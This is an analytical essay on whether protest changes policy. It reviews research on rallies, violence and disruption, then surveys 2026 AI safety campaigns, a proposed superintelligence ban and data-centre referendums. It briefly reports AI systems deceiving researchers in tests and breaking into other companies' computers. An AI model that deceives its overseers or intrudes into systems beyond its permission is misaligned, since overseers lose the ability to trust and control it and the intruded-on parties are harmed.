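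Railways resemble AI closely in their profitability and military value, and their history suggests restraining AI through safety rules. Countries that wanted railways kept building them despite crashes. In 1889 a runaway train at Armagh, in Ireland, killed about 80 people, and within months Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory on passenger lines. Governments could likewise add rules after each AI accident while development continued. Railway engineers could learn from crashes because even the worst ones killed a tiny fraction of the population. The same approach would work for AI only if its first serious accidents were also small enough to recover from.

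## Does protest change policy?

Protest can change what people talk about and sometimes how they vote. There is less evidence that it changes laws, and researchers have hardly studied whether officials enforce the laws that protesters win.

It is hard to tell whether protest changes policy because protests and laws can have the same cause. Suppose an accident at a chemical plant frightens a city. Ten thousand people march, and a month later the council bans the chemical. The march may have persuaded the council, or the accident may have already done so. Comparing many cities doesn't solve the problem, because the biggest marches tend to happen where opinion has shifted most. Researchers therefore look for something that changes the size of a protest without changing what people believe, such as the weather.

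### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first large nationwide rallies on April 15, 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compares counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

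Rain cut attendance at the rallies by about half, which meant about 82 fewer protesters in an average county of 100,000 people. In the congressional elections of November 2010, a rainy county of that size cast about 1,040 fewer Republican votes than a dry one. That is nearly 13 votes for each missing protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republicans more than they converted Democrats.

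The rallies also affected Congress. In 2010, House members from districts where it was dry on the day of the rallies cast about one more conservative vote, out of 24 key votes, than members from districts where it rained. The two groups had voted similarly until 2008.

The result is unlikely to be a coincidence. Rain on the day of the rallies had no clear relation to how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement began, and rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 never had as large a combined effect.

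Madestam and colleagues think the rallies had a lasting effect because future organisers met there. Counties with dry weather for the original rallies had about 13% more local organisers in 2010 and roughly twice as many protesters at that year's rallies. The lasting effect is hard to explain if protest works only by showing politicians what the public thinks. Rain reduces turnout without changing local opinion, so politicians who misjudged opinion from the size of a crowd should have corrected the mistake as better information arrived.

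The estimate of 13 votes per protester is probably too high. Local newspapers also gave more coverage to rallies where it did not rain, so some of the effect may have come from publicity rather than attendance. The paper's national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes implies about seven votes per protester. The Tea Party also had the rare advantage of a major party that was ready to take up its demands.

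### Do other protests work as well?

*Do Protests Work?* (Dickens 2025) reviewed five natural experiments on protest, most of which used rain in this way. Only the studies of the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March gave trustworthy figures for votes per protester. Together they suggest that when an extra 1% of the population marches, the candidates who stand to benefit gain about 12 percentage points. Marches are seldom that large. The Tea Party's average turnout was 0.16%, which would be worth about 2 points.

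The other studies show how easily the method can mislead. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) used rain to study the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. But rain a month before the protests predicted that year's vote nearly as well as rain during them, so Dickens left the study out of the average. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that places with dry weather on the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970, had fewer birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days had no such effect. The obvious explanation is that the demonstrations reduced pollution, but only one of five pollutants showed a clear difference, which makes the health result harder to believe.

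Dickens is 90% confident that protest works in some circumstances, and discloses a donation to PauseAI US, which organises protests about AI.

*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) reports less encouraging results from 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including guns, immigration and the environment. It compared outcomes before and after each wave began, and between places with many protesters and places with few. Internet activity rose substantially, but opinions, votes and laws barely changed. The 2020 Black Lives Matter protests were the exception, increasing both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons infer that protests that break rules have more effect than orderly ones, but one exception in 14 is weak evidence for this, especially as the 2020 protests were also unusually large.

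This is probably the best guide to what an average protest achieves, because it covers whole waves of protest and not just famous successes. It doesn't contradict the Tea Party result, because a rally that leaves behind hundreds of local groups with an election to work on is different from a march that leaves no organization behind.

The answer can also depend on when researchers measure opinion. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes a study in which the 2020 protests at first pushed people to the right but had increased progressive support by November.

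### Peaceful protest and violence

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compares counties within 100 miles of a protest led by Black Americans in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away, using protests from 1960 to 1972. Nearby peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

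The assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968 was followed by 137 violent protests. Using rain as a natural experiment, Wasow estimated that in counties at least 90% white, nearby violence lowered the Democratic vote share in that November's presidential election by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Simpler comparisons produced estimates of less than 2 points. In 10,000 simulated elections without the violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon about 75% of the time, even assuming the violence had an effect of only about 2 points.

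News coverage seems to explain why peaceful and violent protests had different effects. Peaceful protests led to headlines about civil rights, particularly when police or white mobs attacked the marchers, while violent protests led to headlines about riots. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named crime and disorder.

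The evidence that violent protest backfires is stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest helps, because no natural experiment supports the second finding. Counties near peaceful marches may already have been moving towards the Democrats. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns, in an article by Blei, that racial politics have changed greatly since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues also found an exception, in which the 1992 Los Angeles riot made some voters more likely to support spending on schools. Even leaving aside the harm violence does, avoiding it is still the safer choice for a movement. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* reaches the same conclusion, but with only low to moderate confidence, because so much of the research consists of case studies.

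### Does disruption help or hurt?

Few AI campaigners propose violence. A harder choice for most movements is whether to block roads or occupy buildings.

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. People who learned about extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, supported the movement less than people who learned about milder ones. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less. They tended to see extreme tactics as immoral and felt less connected to the protesters. The dilemma is that these tactics also attract attention and put pressure on institutions, according to earlier research.

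James Ozden of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, objects in a critique of the paper that experiments like these show the protest to everyone. In real life, many more people hear about a blockade than about a quiet march. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 3% of them, while a blockade reaches 10 million and wins over 1%. The blockade gains 100,000 supporters and the march 30,000. But if the blockade puts off 1% of the people who hear about it, its publicity loses the movement 100,000 supporters. (The figures are invented.)

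Disruptive protest may be worse than no protest at all, not just less persuasive than a march. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on 8,001 French people. Those who saw extreme tactics were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies than those who saw no protest. More extreme tactics reduced support further. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports milder results from 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, who disliked disruptive activists but showed no sign of turning against climate action. The French result deserves more weight because samples as small as the other two can easily miss a modest effect.

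Disruptive groups may still help their more moderate allies. Their effect on public support for the moderates, called the radical flank effect, can be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if the public blames the whole movement.

In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people just before and after the blockade, and Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, so the rise could have had another cause. But people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence that the blockade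 had an effect.

The study had no comparison group, and people who followed the news closely that week might have heard more about both organisations. Support for climate policies didn't rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil. The French experiment found no radical flank effect, so campaigners shouldn't rely on one.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often claim that a movement can't lose once 3.5% of the population takes part. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth popularised the figure in a 2013 talk. It came from data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan analysed in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). None of the campaigns that reached that size at their peak had failed. In an earlier article, which Wasow cites, Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

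Chenoweth has since called the figure a rule of thumb and acknowledged exceptions. In Bahrain, the uprising that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it. Few campaigns have grown so large, so the rule is based on a small number of cases. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people are more willing to join a revolt when the government already looks weak.

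Even if the rule were reliable, we could learn little from it about AI. The campaigns in the collection tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or break away from a country. A dictator can fall within days if soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and a huge crowd is likely to include their friends and relatives. An AI company depends instead on engineers, chips, investors and customers, and a crowd in the street doesn't take any of these away. Regulation also requires legislators to agree on details and officials to apply them for years.

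The 3.5% threshold is equivalent to about 12 million people in the United States. The enormous New York march for a nuclear freeze in 1982 drew less than 0.5% of the population. The European campaign against GM crops changed policy with crowds far below the threshold. In Hong Kong, turnout passed the threshold on one day in June 2019, when more than 4% of the population marched, even by the police's estimate. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had provoked the protests but rejected the protesters' other demands, and China imposed a harsh security law the next year.

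### From protest to law

A protest usually has to achieve several things before it changes how a company behaves. One is to raise the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes. Someone may agree with the protesters but still choose a candidate based on taxes.

| Step | What studies have found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Large or disruptive protests increase news coverage and online interest | Strong |
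| Opinion | Some protests shift views a little, but most recent American ones did not | Mixed |
| Salience | Concern about civil rights rose and fell with protests in the 1960s | Moderate |
| Party positions | Tea Party rallies moved House members to the right | Moderate, from few cases |
| Statute | Legislators did more on racial issues after the 2020 protests, but most waves changed little | Weak |
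| Enforcement | Few studies follow a law this far | Very weak |

If a protest had a 70% chance of succeeding at each of six steps, it would complete all six about 12% of the time. Some campaigns avoid these low odds by skipping steps, as campaigners against genetically modified food did when they persuaded supermarkets to drop products that most shoppers had been willing to buy.

Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* finds moderate evidence that protest affects opinion, public debate and voting. It finds more mixed evidence on policy, where the effect depends heavily on political institutions and existing opinion. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Olzak and Soule in which environmental protests increased legislators' attention to environmental issues, though attention doesn't necessarily lead to legislation. The fund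 pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in showing that protest works.

EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* describes a more optimistic review of 50 studies, which found that climate protest shifts opinion and news coverage without causing a backlash. The number of studies is less reassuring than it sounds because, as a reader commenting on *Protest movements* points out, about 5% of studies will find a statistically significant effect even if protest does nothing. If researchers ran 1,000 such studies and published only the significant ones, a reviewer would find 50 apparent successes.

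Research on the last two steps mostly compares places, which raises the original problem again. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* reports that cities with large, sustained Black Lives Matter protests were more likely to restrict police use of force, set up civilian oversight or ban no-knock warrants. But those cities may have been more open to reform even before the protests. A ban also may not stop officers from using the practice.

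### Backlash and party loyalty

Just Stop Oil's campaign shows how a protest can attract attention but lose control of what happens next. The group mainly demanded that Britain stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that newspapers wrote far more about Just Stop Oil than about Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. After a surge in coverage of the group, the number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August.

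But in a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil and only 7% could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Most coverage was about the disruption. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters doing so.

The Conservative government used Just Stop Oil's unpopularity against Labour, which had promised to end new oil and gas licences. The energy secretary called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Between May and July 2023, the public went from favouring a ban on new licences to opposing one, mostly because Conservative voters changed their minds. By February 2025, more people again favoured a ban than opposed one. Concern about climate change itself stayed high throughout.

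Berglund and colleagues blame the government for the temporary shift, since few people knew what the protesters wanted. That is reasonable, but the protesters did give the minister a useful insult and politicians a reason to punish protest more severely. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of them to four to five years in prison. Just Stop Oil said in 2025 that it had won its demand and would stop disrupting the public. Nobody can tell whether Labour would have taken the same position without the group.

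American climate policy shows the damage a partisan split can do. In 2008, both main candidates for president supported a limit on carbon emissions. In 2022, Congress passed its largest climate law without a single Republican vote, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. Disruptive climate protest can't have started this split, because the parties had divided long before groups such as Just Stop Oil appeared. Party leaders and industry campaigns are more likely causes. Protest can still deepen a division once it exists. In Social Change Lab's survey, knowing more about Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who already disliked the moderate climate group, and with higher support among people who liked it. The trend was weaker for changes during the blockade.

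### A technical issue without fixed party lines

None of these studies examined a protest about AI, so any prediction is uncertain. AI policy in 2026 resembled climate policy before the parties divided over it. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties even though President Trump was hostile to a slowdown, and AI still mattered little to most voters.

Protest is most likely to help by making AI matter more to people who are already uneasy about it. The effects of the Tea Party protests appeared in the districts where people protested. If AI protests work the same way, many small rallies that leave behind local groups should influence Congress more than one large march in San Francisco.

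Protesters will probably have more influence over whether Congress passes a law than over its details. The nuclear freeze campaign brought arms talks forward but had little influence over their terms. Protesters can use a march to demand that companies slow down, but not to specify which tests an auditor should run, and industry lobbyists will be present when legislators decide such details.

Disruption is riskier for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. Social Change Lab suspects that the radical flank effect works best in large movements, where the public can easily tell radicals from moderates. Half of Britons already supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, but few people could name a moderate AI safety group, so the public might come to associate the whole cause with a disruptive one.

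Greater attention will also give politicians more reason to take sides, even if every protest is peaceful. A party with a large majority can sometimes pass laws alone, but the Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate. If Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, protests could make a federal law less likely even if they raised public concern.

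## Who is campaigning about AI now, and what have they changed?

Voters in dozens of American towns turned against data centres in 2026, but no campaign has yet won a law that limits how powerful an AI model may become. Some campaigners fear human extinction, while others worry about their jobs, artwork or electricity bills.

In June 2025, Social Change Lab saw no mass movement on AI. Its article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, an event that spurs people to act, leaders with a story to tell, money and contacts, and politicians who might listen. By autumn 2026, AI campaigners had some of each. AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, a researcher had resigned with a public warning, and several members of Congress were sympathetic, but street protests still drew small crowds.

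| Who | What they want | How they press for it |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause on training more powerful models | Marches, leaflets and talks |
| StopAI | A permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities | Blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities | Private briefings for lawmakers, draft bills |
| Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development until the public and Congress set rules | Walkouts and petitions |
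| Pull The Plug | Democratic control of AI and action on present harms | Marches |
| Unions and artists | Job protection, and consent and payment for the use of their work | Strikes, contracts and lawsuits |
| Opponents of data centres | No large data centre nearby, or strict limits on it | Petitions, referendums and recall votes |
| Employees of frontier developers | Ways for all developers to slow down together | Public statements and resignations |

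### Committed volunteers, small crowds

PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It wanted individual countries to pause immediately, but argued that none would risk its competitive advantage for long unless the others paused too.

Some of its volunteers give up a great deal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a British astrophysics student who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her degree on hold to campaign. In Germany, Benjamin Schmidt abandoned a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). Olson's theory allows for such people but predicts few of them.

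The turnout fits that prediction. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco on September 17 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In November, several hundred people joined PauseAI's march to Downing Street in London (Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions founded Irreplaceable in August, and on October 20 it organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's offices. If every site had drawn that many, the total would have been about 1,200. The 1982 nuclear freeze march, which Irreplaceable cites as its inspiration, drew nearly a million. Other sites may have drawn more people, and small rallies can matter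 if they leave local groups behind, as the Tea Party's did.

### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI, a British non-profit, focuses on lobbying lawmakers. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the UK's devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The Westminster signatories are roughly 6% of the members of both Houses. A small staff recruited nearly all the signatories in under 18 months by approaching people it didn't know.

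The lawmakers who signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* committed to less than ControlAI wants. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI's own bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would prevent the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the government considered existing rules sufficient.

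ControlAI (2026) also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Legislators in many countries were already discussing AI by then, so some of this would probably have happened anyway. The claim about Canada is more convincing because two ControlAI staff members testified at the hearings. Debates and hearings are what Kitschelt called procedural gains, and British policy on frontier models has not yet changed.

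### An alliance with different enemies

An unusual mix of organisations has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) since March, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's largest federation of unions), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. They all want humans to stay in charge of AI, and most also object to a few companies deciding its future alone.

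The groups campaigning about AI would be satisfied by very different things. An illustrator might accept a licence fee, and a town might accept a data centre that pays for its own electricity. Neither deal would make a dangerous model safer, and a pause on stronger models would do little for a translator already replaced by an existing one. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them.

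Campaigners also disagree about which harms to raise. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which calls for a London march on December 5, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. Irreplaceable tries to combine the causes. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* vows to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and its partners include a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement. A broad message can recruit more people, but it also makes it easier for a politician to satisfy some of them with small concessions and claim to have acted.

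Unions have won the most specific concessions. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI, and actors won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital copy of them. The link between the strikes and these terms is clearer than the link between most campaigns and a law, because the studios agreed to the terms to end the strikes. The contracts protect people who work for those studios but don't limit what AI companies build.

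### What employees can do

Frontier developers find the people who build their models harder to ignore than a small crowd of protesters outside. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of deliberately slowing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

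The statement's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their support makes the warning more credible and the request less demanding. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. That could be useful if each company would slow down but doubts that its rivals would. The closest thing to a result is the September agreement between the United States and China to hold a regular dialogue on AI, though the summer's accidents had given both governments a reason to talk.

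Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Amodei published his plan to slow down four days later, and rival chief executives soon voiced support. Coxon probably influenced when the companies' leaders spoke, and how many people listened, more than what they proposed. Amodei had signed the July statement before the resignation, and his essay relied on the attack on Hugging Face and on AI's growing role in its own development.

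Employees are most powerful when they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board agreed to his return within five days. The employees were defending their chief executive, and probably the value of their shares, so the episode shows how much power staff have but not whether they would use it for safety.

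Google employees protested on principle in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### Should worried staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The basic case for leaving is that skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses them slows down. A resignation can also alert the public, as Coxon's did. And staff who own shares have a financial reason to believe their employer is being careful enough.

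The case for staying at an AI company is that outsiders usually can't study unreleased models or notice when a company breaks its own safety plan. Someone who quits loses that access, and a less worried person may take the job. The July statement attracted attention because the signatories still worked at the companies.

Which case is stronger depends on the job. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer employs 1,000 people to make its models more capable and 100 to make them safer. If 50 capability staff leave, the company loses 5% of that group. If 50 safety staff leave, it loses half of them and can still develop new models almost as fast as before. The contrast is smaller in practice, because customers won't buy models that disobey them, so a company without safety staff would struggle to release products. Even so, Bengio's advice makes the most sense for worried people who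 work on capabilities, and the least for those doing safety work that nobody could do outside the AI companies.

Leaving an AI company is also a collective action problem. One researcher who resigns may lose a fortune in shares and barely delay the next model, while several hundred resigning together could stop it. Staff could reduce the risk of resigning alone by promising to leave only if enough colleagues did the same.

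Some AI company employees have spoken out about the risks without resigning. *Irreplaceable* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in September that "we need to slow down". Such statements harm a company less than a resignation would, and they may even reassure people that the company tolerates dissent.

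### Worried voters with other priorities

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC poll, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a figure that includes people who were only mildly worried.

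Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each, so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. Opinion varies more between countries. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos mostly surveys people online, and in several poorer countries its samples are more urban and better educated than the population. If the differences between countries are real, campaigners will find it harder to build support for a worldwide pause than for an American one.

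Voters can worry about AI without ranking it high among the issues they care about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last when they were asked about 13 issues they cared about. The poll was commissioned by a campaign group founded by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the AI industry had spent millions to defeat. The group would have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the low one easier to believe.

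Two months later, in an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters described AI and data centres as a major or crucial influence on how they had voted for Congress. The election campaign may have made the issue more important to voters, but the two results are also consistent with no change. AI could matter this much to 56% of voters and still rank last if over 60% said the same about each of 12 other issues. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't show how much of the response came from fear of superintelligence and how much from anger about electricity prices.

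Polls about particular bills need more caution. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on September 10, almost two weeks before the bill's sponsors released its text, so respondents could only have judged a description of the bill. Someone who likes the idea of a pause may like it less after hearing that China might not join, or that the bill includes prison sentences.

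### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describe its main parts:

- A permanent ban on superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.
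- A ban on AI with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, or modifying its own functions.
- A pause on the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.
- A duty to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before release.
- Penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

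The ban on precursors could have more immediate effects than the ban on superintelligence. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model had tried to deceive researchers, and other models have shown some deception in tests. Read literally, the ban might cover models already on sale, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow. A different problem with the definition of superintelligence is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

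Deadlock in Washington usually lets companies carry on as they are, but the pause would make AI companies wait until the new department was running and had written its rules. Supporters may see this as a strength, but an administration could prolong the pause indefinitely by never finishing the rules.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It would need Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. It will also expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an ally that endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, called for "a more measured approach", though it praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously.

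Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan on September 3, five days before Coxon's resignation, so neither Coxon nor the employees inspired it. Fortune reports that possible presidential candidates then rushed out their own proposals. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The bill may have made such measures look moderate, but the summer's accidents and the candidates' ambitions could explain the measures equally well.

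### Forty votes against data centres

Opponents of data centres have won the most victories. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed an anti-data-centre referendum by about two to one, the first of its kind according to Katzenberger (2026) in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

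On November 3, voters in ten states went against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities, including Piqua, and, in four others, bans on centres using more than 25 megawatts. Several votes elsewhere were only advisory. Piqua's voters also recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta.

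A score of 40 out of 41 exaggerates national opposition, because votes are most likely in towns where opponents have already organised. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A year earlier, 44% of Americans in a poll cited by Fortune (2025) said they would welcome one nearby. Opinion has probably hardened since then, though the two polls used different questions and samples.

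Voters opposed the data centres for reasons other than AI safety. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports worries about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years. Most of these voters would have had the same complaints about a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

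Opposition also reached state politics. On September 21, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, told regulators to halt data centre permits. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. Abbott's order is good evidence of political pressure, since it came only six weeks before the election. His defeat is weaker evidence, since single issues rarely decide statewide races, as Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, and many voters were angry about the cost of living. But party loyalty doesn't explain everything. In Michigan's August primaries, voters turned against Democrats who had supported data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

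### Why a building is easier to stop than a model

A data centre's neighbours are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise. Suppose one would cost each of 2,000 nearby households $3,000 in noise, higher bills and lower property values. Each has a good reason to attend a council meeting. If the same $6 million loss fell evenly on all of America's roughly 130 million households, each would lose less than five cents, and nobody would turn up. (The losses are invented.)

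The neighbours also need to win only one local decision. A developer can't build without local permission, so a hesitant council is enough to stop a project, whereas a limit on AI models requires a majority in Congress to agree on a text. Organising for the same demand is harder across a larger area. Opponents of one site in Marana, Arizona, collected about 2,800 signatures for a referendum, though the town clerk rejected them on a technicality. A proposed Ohio-wide ban needed 413,487 signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

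A ban on a building is also easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether it is there. The biggest difference is that a town can avoid a data centre's noise and water use by turning it away, even if the company builds it in the next county. The town can't avoid the danger from an AI model this way, because the model is just as dangerous to it wherever it is trained.

Enough local refusals could still slow AI development. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* reported that in the spring at least 11 states were considering a pause on construction. But frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI chips and can outbid most other customers, so a shortage of computing power would probably hurt smaller companies and universities first.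 It would also leave less for safety research, and some projects would move abroad. None of the November measures that Trapnell describes set any condition on the models a data centre could train or run.
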